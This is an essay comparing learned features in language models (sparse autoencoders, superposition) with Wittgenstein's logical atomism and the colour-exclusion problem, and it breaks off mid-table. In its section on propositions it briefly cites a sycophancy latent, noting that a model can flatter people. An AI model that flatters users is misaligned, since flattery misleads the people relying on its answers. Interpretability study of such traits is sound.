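# Can Learned Features Serve as Logically Independent Atoms of Meaning?

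## What a feature is, and five things "independent" can mean

In neural network research, a feature is a property of the input that researchers take a network to represent internally, such as a text being in French or a photograph showing a dog's snout. Features are central to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside these networks. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, turns text into long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, so many interpretability researchers describe the lists as sums of features, each with its own meaning.

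This idea closely resembles logical atomism, a philosophical theory that Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein developed in the early twentieth century. Logical atomism built meaning from elementary propositions, and in Wittgenstein's version no elementary proposition implied or excluded another. Wittgenstein later gave up that requirement because of cases such as colour, where "this point is red" rules out "this point is green". Whether features have the same problem depends on what "independent" means, and the word is used in at least five senses.

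### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, which is a list of numbers called activations, often thousands long. Each position in the list is a neuron, and most neurons stand for more than one thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

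The linear representation hypothesis puts the meaning in directions instead. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, and the hypothesis is the claim that an activation vector is a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ

Here x is the text, f(x) is the activation vector, zᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is present in x, and aᵢ is feature i's direction. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its vector should contain some amount of a tennis direction, a Novak Djokovic direction, a championship-match direction and an England direction, among others, and none of the direction for algebraic geometry. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear, so working out that a text is about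 tennis can be arbitrarily complicated.

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a model that can talk about almost anything presumably needs far more features than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Features stored this way interfere with one another. If the tennis and badminton directions overlap a little, a text about tennis also registers as very slightly about badminton. This interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that any one text has only a few of them.

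The number of dimensions needed to store features depends on how they are read back out. If there are m features, at most k are active at once, and any method of reading is allowed, the requirement is roughly k·log(m/k) dimensions. This result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The requirement is stricter if each feature must be recoverable by a linear probe, which is a single weighted sum of the activations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, prove that about k²·log m dimensions are then enough, and that the number cannot be much lower. In both cases m appears only inside the logarithm, so a modest number of dimensions can hold a very large number of features.

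None of this settles which properties count as features. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions without committing to any. The first counts any function of the input as a feature. That would include "cat plus car", which seems wrong because it looks like a mixture of two features. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network might discover before we do. The third, which they use as a working definition, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular.

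### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

The hypothesis supplies no list of directions. The usual tool for finding one is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active parts. Those parts are its latents. Write h for an activation vector. The SAE's encoder computes a value for each latent,

uᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·(h − b) + cᵢ)

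That is, it subtracts a fixed offset b, measures how far the remainder points along the latent's own detecting direction wᵢ, adds a constant, and turns anything negative into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction vᵢ per latent:

ĥ = b + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers so as to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

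‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|u₁| + |u₂| + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total latent activity multiplied by λ, so minimizing the loss tends to produce good reconstructions that use few latents. Each vᵢ has length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to match.

The full set of directions vᵢ is the SAE's dictionary, which usually contains many more directions than there are neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. The largest SAE later trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had 34 million latents, of which around 100 were active at a time.

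This procedure uses no labels, so a latent has no name at first. A person or another model has to look at the texts on which it fires and guess what it detects. The latent may match a feature, only part of one, or nothing recognisable.

### From features to propositions

Implication and exclusion are relations between propositions, and a direction in activation space is not a proposition because it is neither true nor false. To compare features with Wittgenstein's elementary propositions, we therefore need a proposition for each feature. The simplest is "feature i is active on input x", which is true when zᵢ(x) is above zero, or above some higher threshold, since activation comes in degrees. With m features, there are m such propositions about each text, and we can ask which of the 2ᵐ combinations of true and false could occur.

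*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes finding out which concepts are active in a system from finding out what the system believes or wants. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, thinks that many SAE latents may correspond to concepts, though just under half of those in Claude 3 Sonnet seem to be interpretable at all. The best-known latent fires on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. A latent for unsafe code may instead stand for a whole proposition, that this code is unsafe. A latent for sycophancy may track a trait of the model's behaviour, since a system can flatter people without having any concept of flattery. Some latents might even encode attitudes such as uncertainty. A list of active concepts also leaves out how they combine. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing either "Kill humans" or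 "Don't kill humans".

"The bridge feature is active" is a claim about the text and the model's state. It doesn't imply that the model represents any statement about the bridge as true.

The difference matters for exclusion. A text can mention both red and green, although no point can be both colours. Features that mean "mentions red" and "mentions green" can therefore occur in any combination, and the colour problem comes up only for features that mean something like "this point is red". Language models do seem to have features of this second kind. Chalmers discusses a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello, in which probes could detect whether there was a black tile on a given square. "Black tile on e4" and "white tile on e4" exclude each other, as red and green do at a single point.

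### Five senses of "independent"

| Sense | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Every combination of true and false is possible | A text can be in French, about tennis, both or neither |
| Statistical | Knowing one gives no information about the other: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) | Heads on each of two fair coins |
| Geometric | The directions are at right angles (orthogonal), or at least none is a weighted sum of the others (linearly independent) | The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
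| Interventional | One can change while the other stays fixed | Translating a tennis report from French into English leaves its topic alone |
| Semantic | A unit has its meaning whatever else has meaning | "Salt" can mean what it does in a language with no word for "pepper" |

Researchers easily slip from one of these senses to another, especially from the geometric to the logical. Red and green show why that is a mistake. Suppose a model represents red with the direction (1, 0) and green with the direction (0, 1). A red point then produces the vector (1, 0), a green point (0, 1), and a blue point (0, 0). The two directions are orthogonal, and each colour can be read off without interference from the other. But no point produces (1, 1), because no point is both red and green. The geometry determines which vector the model would assign to something red and green all over, but not whether such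 a thing could exist.

Logically independent features can also have directions that are not orthogonal. Garg and colleagues use the features "cat" and "happy", which are clearly logically independent. Suppose cat has the direction (1, 0) and happy the direction (0.6, 0.8), which are about 53° apart. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the cat direction and 0 for the happy one, and the probe (0, 1.25) does the opposite, so both features can be read perfectly. Each feature's probe needs to be orthogonal to the *other* features' directions, but the directions themselves may overlap.

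Geometry can also track statistics in a way that few people would guess. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to squeeze made-up features into two dimensions. Where two features always occurred together, the networks tended to place them at right angles. Where two features never occurred together, the networks placed them in opposite directions. The orthogonal pairs were thus the most strongly correlated ones. Whether large models do the same is unclear, but it is enough to show that a right angle is poor evidence of statistical independence. (Opposite directions suit exclusive features rather well. If red is +1 and green is −1 on a single line, "both" has no place of its own to go, and nothing is lost.)

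Linear independence, the weaker geometric sense, is impossible for a dictionary with more directions than dimensions, because some direction must be a weighted sum of others. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, noted this about codes for images long before anyone applied the method to language models. One can still require every *small* group of directions to be linearly independent. Peng and colleagues build a condition of this kind into their version of the hypothesis, because it guarantees that only one sparse set of feature strengths fits a given activation.

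If two features each occur sometimes but not always, statistical independence implies logical independence. All four combinations of presence and absence then have positive probability, so all four must be possible. It follows that if one such feature entails or excludes the other, the two can't be statistically independent. Correlated features, however, can still be logically independent. A text can mention Djokovic without discussing tennis, or discuss tennis without mentioning him, even though he is mentioned more often in texts about tennis.

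Intervention can happen in two places, the activations or the input. In activation space, one can add the green direction to the vector for a red point and get (1, 1), a valid vector that no input produces. In the input, one can't paint a point green and leave it red. In the Othello case, researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile on e4 to the pattern for a white one, and the model then made moves that suited a white tile. This edit replaced black with white, whereas adding white while holding black fixed would not have described any possible board.

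Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that the linear representation hypothesis implicitly assumes that the data come from independently varying factors, because it treats concepts as directions that one can manipulate independently. That doesn't seem to follow, since one can push a vector along either of two directions no matter how often the two features occur together in real text. But if the features rarely occur apart, such a push may put the model in a state it never reached in training, and its behaviour there may tell us little about how it normally works.

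The semantic sense is the hardest to test. The closest statement of it in the technical literature is what Elhage and colleagues call decomposability, which they consider the most important property on their list. A network's activations are decomposable if they break down into features whose meanings stay the same however strongly the other features are present. For example, a tennis feature must mean tennis whether or not the French feature is active. Full semantic independence also requires that the feature would still mean tennis if the model had no features for other sports. Logical independence doesn't guarantee this kind of independence. "Ann is a buyer" and "Bob is a seller" can be true or false in any combination, but neither "buyer" nor "seller" could mean what it does in a language that had no notion of selling.

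### Indivisible, unique and complete

People who call features the "atoms" of a model often have three further properties in mind, and none of the five senses of independence guarantees any of them. Two fair coins illustrate this. Let A be "the first coin shows heads", B "the second coin shows heads" and C "the coins match". A and B are logically and statistically independent, and so are A and C. Each pair distinguishes all four outcomes, and each can be translated into the other, since A and C together determine B. Independence therefore doesn't make a set of units unique.

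It also doesn't make them indivisible. C can be described as a compound of A and B, but B can equally be described as a compound of A and C, so we need some further reason to prefer one description. Peng and colleagues look for that reason in sparsity. A vocabulary with the single word "sidewalktree" saves effort for someone who always sees a sidewalk and a tree together, but describing a tree on its own then takes an extra word to cancel the sidewalk. Indivisible units can also fail to be independent. For example, red and green may well have no simpler parts, but they exclude each other.

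Completeness requires that the units leave nothing out. A on its own is independent, since it has no other unit to depend on, but it misses half of what happened. Bricken and colleagues treat completeness as a separate criterion when they ask how much of a layer's contribution to the model's performance their dictionary accounts for.

### Where independence enters the method

The loss used to train an SAE contains an assumption about whether features are independent, though the person training it may hold no view on the question. The form of the loss comes from neuroscience. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) wanted to explain why cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to short edges at particular angles. They modelled small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of basic patterns, and minimised squared error plus a penalty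 on each weight. Most of the 144 patterns they obtained were small and oriented, much like what the cells respond to. They also interpreted the two terms of the loss probabilistically, and this interpretation carries over to SAEs.

Hold the directions fixed, and suppose that an activation h is the sum ĥ plus random Gaussian noise of variance σ². The probability of h, given the latent values, is then proportional to exp(−‖h − ĥ‖²/2σ²). Suppose also that before anyone looks at h, the probability of a set of latent values is proportional to exp(−λ(|u₁| + |u₂| + …)). This second assumption is the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, and the most probable latent values are those that make the product largest, or its negative logarithm smallest:

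‖h − ĥ‖²/2σ² + λ(|u₁| + |u₂| + …)

This is the SAE's loss, apart from a rescaling of λ. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) gives the full proof. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the prior equals exp(−λ|u₁|) × exp(−λ|u₂|) × …, with one factor for each latent. Variables are statistically independent when their joint probability factors in this way. The absolute value only sets the shape of each factor, which is highest at zero. The independence comes from the penalty being a sum. Olshausen (1996) made this connection explicit in *Learning linear, sparse, factorial codes*.

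This prior is wrong for exclusive features. Suppose red and green each hold at a tenth of all points. If they were independent, both would hold at one point in a hundred. In fact they never hold together, but the penalty for having both is just the sum of their separate penalties, with nothing added for the impossible combination.

The L1 penalty also makes no reduction for features that always occur together. Take two orthogonal directions of length 1 and an activation that is their sum. Two separate latents, each with the value 1, incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points along the diagonal reconstructs the same activation with the value √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If the two features never occur apart, the merged latent therefore gives a lower loss.

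A prior is a starting assumption, and the reconstruction term can override it, so latents can come out as correlated as the data require. Some newer SAEs also drop the L1 penalty and keep only the k largest latents, which gives a different prior, one in which k active latents mean that all the rest are off. Some evidence suggests that such priors matter in practice, though it concerns independence between positions in the input. Lubana and colleagues, and then Mencattini and colleagues, show that the usual loss treats neighbouring text tokens or image patches as independent of one another. When Mencattini and colleagues replaced that assumption for images with one that lets neighbouring patches share features, their SAE recovered the known concepts in synthetic data better in 288 of 300 settings. These results don't show what a better prior *between features* would do.

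An SAE only approximates the most probable code, because finding it exactly would take a separate optimisation for every activation and the encoder makes a single pass. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that no encoder of this kind can recover every sparse code when there are fewer dimensions than features. This is a worst-case result, and under milder assumptions about which codes occur, such encoders can do well with high probability. Bricken and colleagues chose the weak encoder deliberately, because it scales to billions of activations and because they worried that a stronger method might find features that the model itself cannot use. A latent can therefore be inactive on a text where its feature is present, merely because a single pass failed to detect it.

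## Red and green at one point: why Wittgenstein gave up independent propositions

A sparse autoencoder's loss is based on the assumption that features are independent, but the autoencoder can still learn dependent features if the data favor them. In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, the young Wittgenstein (1922) allowed no exceptions to independence. He held that analysis would break every proposition down into elementary propositions, each of which could be true or false regardless of whether the others were true.

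### What independence was for

An elementary proposition in the *Tractatus* is a combination of names, each standing for an object with no parts. Every other proposition is a truth-function of elementary ones, which means that their truth or falsity determines whether it is true. For example, anyone who knows whether it is raining and whether it is cold also knows whether "it is raining or it is cold" is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Logical Atomism* (2004) also lists the theses that each proposition has exactly one final analysis and that elementary propositions are mutually independent (*Tractatus* 4.211 and 5.134). Wittgenstein's units therefore had to be independent, indivisible and uniquely determined.

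Wittgenstein set out truth-functions in truth tables, which have one row for each way of assigning true (T) or false (F) to the elementary propositions, so n propositions give 2ⁿ rows. A tautology, such as "it is raining or it is not raining", is true in every row, and a contradiction is false in every row. Any other proposition is true in some rows and false in others, so we have to look at the world to find out whether it is true. In *Color incompatibility and predicates of degree*, Speaks (2007) describes this three-way division as exclusive and exhaustive. It leaves no room for a necessary truth that isn't a tautology, and Wittgenstein accepts this in the *Tractatus*, where he says that the only necessity is logical necessity (6.37).

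The scheme works only if elementary propositions are independent. If two of them, p and q, could never both be true, "p and q" would be necessarily false. Yet its truth table would have a T in the row where both are true, so we would wrongly class it as an ordinary factual claim. The same thing happens if p implies q. "If p then q" would be necessarily true, but its table would have an F in the row where p is true and q is false. We can identify every necessity from truth tables only if every row is a real possibility, which is what logical independence means.

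Monk (2016), in *'One of the Great Intellects of His Time'*, explains why Wittgenstein originally held that atomic propositions are independent. Wittgenstein thought that logical relations hold between propositions, never between facts in the world. An atomic proposition states a simple fact, and no simple fact is necessary, so the truth of one atomic proposition can't follow from the truth or falsity of others.

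Wittgenstein gave no examples of elementary propositions. In 1915 he had thought that small patches in the visual field might be simple objects, but he later told the philosopher Norman Malcolm that deciding what was simple had not been his business as a logician. So if two propositions turned out to exclude each other, he could reply that they were not elementary. Andrew Lugg's *Wittgenstein on Colour Exclusion* (2015) points out that Wittgenstein drew this conclusion about "A is red" and "A is green" in a notebook entry of January 1917.

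### The colour problem and Ramsey's objection

"This point is red" looks about as simple as a proposition can be, but if it is true, we know without checking that "this point is green" is false. In remark 6.3751 of the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein calls it "logically impossible" for two colours to be at one place in the visual field, because the logical structure of colour excludes it. He adds that two elementary propositions can never contradict each other. Statements about the colour of a point must therefore have hidden parts.

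"Tom is a bachelor" and "Tom is married" look equally simple, and their wording doesn't show that they are incompatible. Once we analyse "bachelor" into "unmarried" and "man", together they imply that Tom is married and not married, which is a contradiction in form. Wittgenstein needed a similar analysis of red and green.

He had no such analysis, but he described how the contradiction appears in physics. A particle can't have two velocities at once, which means it can't be in two places at once, which means particles in different places at the same time can't be identical.

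Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who had translated the book, wrote in his 1923 review that this only moved the difficulty. Even if a physicist could explain what we mean by "red" in terms of particles, we would still have to explain why one particle can't be in two places at once. Saying that it is in two places doesn't look like "p and not p" either. Its impossibility seems to be a necessary property of space, time and matter, and the *Tractatus* doesn't allow for necessities of that kind.

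Proops (2011), in *Logical Atomism in Russell and Wittgenstein*, shows that Wittgenstein had seen this gap years earlier. In August 1916 he wrote in his notebook that the impossibility for particles looked "more like" a logical one than the impossibility for colours did, and he expected the rest to follow from the structure of space and particles. So the *Tractatus* contained a conjecture, which Ramsey doubted, that further analysis would eventually reach a formal contradiction.

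### Why two units of brightness are not one unit and another

Wittgenstein did little philosophy for most of the 1920s. He returned to Cambridge in January 1929 and wrote *Some Remarks on Logical Form* for a meeting of the Aristotelian Society that July, but he disowned the paper and spoke about infinity in mathematics instead. He still believed that analysis must end in elementary propositions, which he now called atomic, and that one could discover their form only by examining the phenomena themselves. When he examined the visual field, he found that describing it required numbers.

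If we lay a grid over everything we can see, we can write a rectangular patch that runs from 6 to 9 on one axis and from 3 to 8 on the other as [6–9, 3–8], and the statement that it is red as "[6–9, 3–8] R". Any description with fewer possibilities would miss differences that we can see. Wittgenstein says that numbers must also appear wherever a property comes in degrees, such as length, pitch or brightness, and that one degree always excludes every other. If you tell someone that it is eighty degrees outside and they ask whether it is also ninety, they haven't understood you.

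Wittgenstein had once hoped to explain this exclusion by treating a statement of degree as a list that ends with "and nothing else", as in "my pocket contains a penny, a shilling, two keys and nothing else". If brightness worked the same way, "two units and no more" would formally contradict "three units and no more", because the second asserts a third unit that the first denies. Colours could exclude each other for a similar reason, since red would contain every degree of red and no degree of blue.

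This requires building statements of degree out of statements about single units. Let b be one unit of brightness, let E(b) be the statement that a thing E has that unit, and let E(2b) be the statement that E has two. The obvious analysis is

E(2b) = E(b) & E(b)

But saying something twice adds nothing to saying it once. "It is raining and it is raining" means that it is raining, and E(b) & E(b) means E(b). So a thing with two units of brightness would be no brighter than a thing with one. Two pennies in a pocket don't raise this problem because they are different coins, and we can mention each separately.

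So perhaps the units of brightness are different things as well:

E(2b) = E(b′) & E(b″)

Something with only one unit of brightness must have either b′ or b″, and we can ask which. Wittgenstein calls this question obviously absurd. Two equally bright lamps might differ because one had b′ and the other b″. Proops reconstructs a more careful version of the analysis, which counts a thing's degrees of brightness, and finds the same flaw in it. The analysis treats a degree of brightness as a sort of particle that makes things bright by attaching to them.

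Putting the units in order, so that nothing has b″ unless it has b′, would make b′ the answer to "which one?" every time, but it would also make E(b″) imply E(b′). Independent propositions cannot imply one another, just as they cannot exclude one another.

Wittgenstein concluded that a statement of degree can't be analysed further, and that the number belongs inside the atomic proposition. Two failed attempts at an analysis don't prove this. Lugg complains in *Wittgenstein on Colour, 1916–1950* (2025) that Wittgenstein states the conclusion without proving it, and others have since tried to rescue independence with cleverer analyses. But if Wittgenstein was right, "E has two units of brightness" and "E has three units of brightness" are both atomic, and they can't both be true. He admitted that this contradicted the *Tractatus*.

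### A truth table with a missing row

Wittgenstein then says that atomic propositions cannot contradict one another but may exclude one another. He writes "R P T" for the statement that colour R is at place P at time T, and "B P T" for the same statement about colour B. The gap in "( ) P T" has room for only one colour, just as a chair has room for only one person. "Brown now sits in this chair" and "Jones now sits in this chair" exclude one another in the same way.

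With red and blue as the two colours, the difference shows up in the top row of the truth table:

| Red here now | Blue here now | Both, if this were a contradiction | Both, on the 1929 view |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | F | (row deleted) |
| T | F | F | F |
| F | T | F | F |
| F | F | F | F |

A contradiction is false in all four rows of the truth table. But writing F in the top row treats "red here and blue here" as a possible situation in which the combined statement is false. Wittgenstein thinks there is no such situation, so he deletes the row. On this view, "this point is red and blue" is nonsense rather than false, and our notation fails to prevent us from writing it.

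*On a Philosophical Motivation for Mutilating Truth Tables* (Silva, 2016) relates the deleted row to the much older logical distinction between contraries and contradictories. Contraries can't both be true but can both be false. For example, a table can't be both three metres and four metres long, but it can be neither. Contradictories, such as "it is raining" and "it is not raining", can't both be true and can't both be false. Deleting the top row makes two propositions contraries, and deleting the bottom row as well makes them contradictories.

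With two colours, exclusion removes one row in four, and the share removed grows quickly as colours are added. Ten independent colours would allow 1,024 combinations at a point, but if no two can be there together, only 11 remain, one for each colour and one for none of them. If those ten were all the colours there are, the last case would disappear too, because the *Tractatus* says that a speck in the visual field must have some colour (2.0131). The Othello features from the previous section behave the same way. The table for "black tile on c4" and "white tile on c4" has three rows, since c4 can be empty but can't hold two tiles. The table for e4 also loses the "neither" row, because e4 is one of the four central squares that hold tiles from the start.

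The *Tractatus* used truth tables for every subject, with no need to know what p and q were about. Now that some rows must be deleted, we have to know which ones before we can draw the table, and that depends on whether p and q are about colours, lengths or tiles. Wittgenstein expected a perfect notation to have rules of syntax for excluding these rows, but he said that nobody could lay them down until the analysis of the phenomena was complete, and it was not. Proops notes that the impossibility of having both exactly one and exactly two degrees of brightness had become irreducibly mathematical, contrary to the *Tractatus* doctrine that all necessity is logical.

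Indivisibility survived all this, since the atomic propositions of 1929 have no simpler propositions inside them.

### The whole ruler at once

The *Tractatus* had compared a proposition to a ruler laid against reality. On 25 December 1929, at the home of the philosopher Moritz Schlick in Vienna, Wittgenstein said he now preferred to compare a whole system of propositions to the ruler, because someone who holds a ruler to an object applies all of its marks at once. If we see that the object ends at the tenth mark, we know without another measurement that it doesn't reach the eleventh. In the same way, someone who sees that a point is blue also knows that it isn't red, green or yellow.

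This explains the exclusions better than a list of forbidden rows does. A measurement gives one reading, so it rules out every other reading at once, however many marks the scale has. In *Philosophical Remarks*, which he compiled in 1930, Wittgenstein wrote that the concept of an elementary proposition had lost "all of its earlier significance". The rules that truth tables give for "and", "or" and "not" were only part of the grammar of those words. He also thought he should have noticed this sooner, since he had already said in the *Tractatus* that a coloured thing sits in a space of possible colours.

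Silva describes the new position as a kind of logical holism, in which no proposition in such a system can be logically isolated. On this view, we would need to know the whole system of colours to understand a denial that something is blue, for example. This claim is about semantic independence, and it goes further than what the missing row shows. Two statements can exclude each other even if someone understands only one of them, and children presumably learn "red" well before "turquoise". The ruler comparison makes it plausible that a person must grasp some of the scale to use a mark on it, though perhaps not all of it, because a mark gives a length only through its place on the scale.

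A ruler is also too simple a model for colour. As Lugg observes, it explains why a point has only one colour but not why there is a reddish yellow and no reddish green. For this Wittgenstein used a colour octahedron, a double pyramid with red, yellow, green and blue around the middle and with white and black at the two tips. Red and yellow are neighbours on it, while red and green are at opposite corners. So red excludes yellow and green alike as the colour of a point, but only green is excluded as something to mix with. A list of which colours exclude which would leave out this arrangement. (Days of the week, which language models also have to represent, likewise exclude one another and come in a fixed order.)

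### Did colour bring the system down?

Many scholars think the problem of colour exclusion brought down Wittgenstein's first philosophy. Peter Hacker, whom Silva quotes, wrote that it "collapsed over its inability to solve one problem". Monk gives much of the credit to Ramsey, whose criticisms, in his review of the *Tractatus* and in person, convinced Wittgenstein that the book was flawed and drew him back to Cambridge.

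Lugg thinks this story reverses cause and effect. On his reading, Wittgenstein meant the passage about particles as a parallel to the colour case, not an analysis of it, and the explanation is in the opening claim about the logical structure of colour. A colour statement assigns a point a position in colour space, which we can write as c(A) = red. Since a function has only one value for each argument, c(A) can't be both red and green, just as a city can't have two latitudes. This is a mathematical impossibility, but Lugg argues that Wittgenstein could call it logical because he followed Russell in taking mathematics to be part of logic.

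Lugg also points out that Russell, who rarely kept quiet about mistakes, didn't mention the problem in his introduction to the *Tractatus*, and that Ramsey seems never to have repeated his objection after going through the book with Wittgenstein in Austria. Wittgenstein had also trained as an engineer and knew that many quantities in mechanics, such as momentum, have degrees, so it is hard to believe that degrees of brightness took him by surprise in 1929.

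Lugg's best evidence is a manuscript from early 1929. Before Wittgenstein drafted the remarks that went into the paper, he was asking whether one can do coordinate geometry in the visual field, and he wrote that he was "thrown back against my will on arithmetic". Lugg infers that Wittgenstein put numbers into atomic propositions because of worries about geometry and mathematics, and that his new account of colour followed from this.

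That order of events is plausible, though Lugg calls the evidence circumstantial. The silence of Russell and Ramsey is weaker evidence, since people leave out objections for many reasons. Wittgenstein says in the 1929 paper that he used to think statements of degree could be analysed. So he had already considered degrees, but had relied on an answer he now believed was wrong.

It's also doubtful that the appeal to functions could have saved the *Tractatus*. "c(A) = red" and "c(A) = green" exclude each other just as the original sentences did. If they are elementary, independence fails, and if they are not, we still have to find their independent parts. Lugg offers a formula on which "A is red and green" amounts to "A has red, A has green, and A does not have two colours". This is a contradiction only because of the final clause. Without it, "A has red" and "A has green" are logically compatible,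 which is what the *Tractatus* needed to deny.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that Wittgenstein had given up mutual independence by the end of 1929. He kept the idea of a final analysis a little longer, until 1931–32 by Proops's dating, and Proops traces the break largely to the word "everything". The *Tractatus* had treated "everything is F" as a long conjunction, "a is F and b is F and c is F", and so on, without properly considering what happens if the list never ends. In 1932 Wittgenstein told his students that this came from a deeper mistake, confusing logical analysis with chemical analysis. He had assumed that each proposition already had a definite composition that someone would eventually discover. By February 1933 he thought that the idea of a final analysis made no sense, and he gave up the hope of finding indivisible, uniquely determined units.

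## Four colours from two independent propositions: what a rescue costs

In 2012 the philosopher Sarah Moss argued that Wittgenstein had given up independence too soon. Her paper, *Solving the Color Incompatibility Problem*, accepts that "this point is red" and "this point is green" exclude each other and so can't both be elementary, but shows how to find more basic propositions that are independent.

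### Two propositions for four colours

Suppose a point must be exactly one of red, yellow, green or blue. Let P1 be "the point is red or yellow" and P2 "the point is red or green".

| Colour of the point | P1: red or yellow | P2: red or green |
|---|---|---|
| Red | T | T |
| Yellow | T | F |
| Green | F | T |
| Blue | F | F |

Each of the four combinations of truth values for P1 and P2 goes with a colour, so all four are possible, and the two propositions are logically independent. The combinations also define the colours, so "red" means "P1 and P2" and "green" means "P2 but not P1". Anyone who calls the point both red and green therefore asserts both P1 and not-P1, a formal contradiction. The *Tractatus* had promised an analysis like this but did not supply one.

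The same method works for any 2ⁿ possibilities that exclude one another, provided one of them must hold. We label each possibility with a different string of n ones and zeros, and make the i-th proposition true exactly when the label of the actual possibility has a 1 in place i. These n propositions are independent because every string labels a possibility, and their truth values together determine which possibility holds. Moss extends the method to a continuous range of colours by using infinitely long strings.

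Moss argues that what counts as simple depends on the language, in reply to the objection that "red or yellow" is plainly a compound of two simpler statements. In a language with single words for P1 and P2, "red" would be the compound. Similarly, in the earlier example of the two coins, we could treat "the coins match" as either basic or derived.

Young (2004), in *Wittgenstein's Tractatus Project as Philosophy of Information*, had already proposed a similar solution, based on how computers store colours. One 8-bit format uses three binary digits for red, three for green and two for blue, so eight independent yes-or-no facts give 256 colours. Binary digits also avoid Wittgenstein's puzzle about brightness, which was that if a thing has only one of two units, nobody can say which one it has. If the units come in sizes 1, 2 and 4, a lamp of brightness 3 has the 1 and the 2, a lamp of brightness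 2 has only the 2, and having one unit never implies having another. But saying that a lamp has the 1 amounts to saying that its brightness is an odd number (1, 3, 5 or 7), which nobody can see by looking at the lamp.

### Three colours, or 257

The construction fails if we take blue away, leaving three colours. One proposition distinguishes only two cases, and two independent propositions need four. In general, n independent propositions need 2ⁿ cases, which is never three.

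Moss's remedy is to split one of the possibilities. For example, we could divide green into "green while it's raining" and "green while it's dry", which makes four possibilities along with red and yellow. P2 then becomes "the point is red, or it is green and it's raining", which is odd because a statement about colour now depends on the weather. The repair also fails once we describe the weather at red and yellow points, because three colours and two kinds of weather make six possibilities. Every further independent yes-or-no fact doubles the number, to 12, 24, 48 and so on, and none of these is a power of two.

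Young considers what would happen if people could distinguish 257 colours, one too many for eight binary digits. Nine digits allow 512, and he asks why our language shouldn't have 512 colour terms even if we only ever apply 257 of them. But if the other 255 terms describe possible colours, there were more than 257 colours to begin with. Otherwise, their combinations of digits have to be ruled out, like the truth-table rows that Wittgenstein had to delete.

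Button (2016), in *Exclusion problems and the cardinality of logical space*, proves the general result that independent atomic propositions can describe a space of possibilities exactly when the number of possibilities is a power of two. The number must be a power of two because n independent propositions have 2ⁿ combinations of truth values. For the other half of the proof, suppose there are 2ⁿ possibilities and imagine n switches, which have 2ⁿ patterns of on and off. Whatever the possibilities are about, we can pair them with the patterns in any way we like and let each atomic proposition be true when a certain switch is on.

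Moss knew she needed this condition. She assumes that the number of possible worlds is a power of two, and calls the assumption weak. Button replies that the assumption is logically equivalent to what she wants to show. Possibilities can be split only until they are complete possible worlds, which have no parts to divide them into. It's also hard to see why anyone would believe that the number of possible worlds is a power of two unless they already believed in independent atoms.

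The number of possible states may well be infinite, and in some infinite cases independent atoms exist. If there are infinitely many points, one for each whole number, and each can be red, yellow or green, then there are exactly as many ways to colour them all as there are infinite strings of ones and zeros, so independent atoms exist. Some of those atoms must concern several points at once, though, because each point on its own still has three possible colours. Other infinite cases have no set of independent atoms. For a lamp whose brightness can be any whole number of units, finitely many atoms would give too few combinations and infinitely many would give too many.

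### Too many solutions

Even where independent atoms exist, Button thinks we should be unhappy with them. He imagines a "Heat Space" in which each point of space and time has exactly one temperature, and temperature varies continuously from point to point. A point at 17 kelvins can't also be at 18, and it can't be surrounded by points that are abruptly hotter, so its temperature rules out others both at that point and elsewhere. Yet the number of possible temperature distributions is a power of two, so a list of independent on/off switches can describe them all.

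We have no idea what these switches do. Flicking one might make every hot place cold, and flicking the next might freeze a scattered set of points. Button also describes a rival analysis in which each atom pairs a "Yin" with a "Yang", and he sketches a way to construct infinitely many more. We can't work out which analysis is right from the description of Heat Space. Physics seems unlikely to help, since it also uses many quantities that come in degrees, and different degrees exclude one another.

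In a finite example we can count the rivals. Suppose that there are eight colours, and that a point must have exactly one. Three independent propositions are enough to distinguish them:

| Colour | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | T | T | T |
| Orange | T | T | F |
| Yellow | T | F | T |
| Green | T | F | F |
| Blue | F | T | T |
| Purple | F | T | F |
| White | F | F | T |
| Black | F | F | F |

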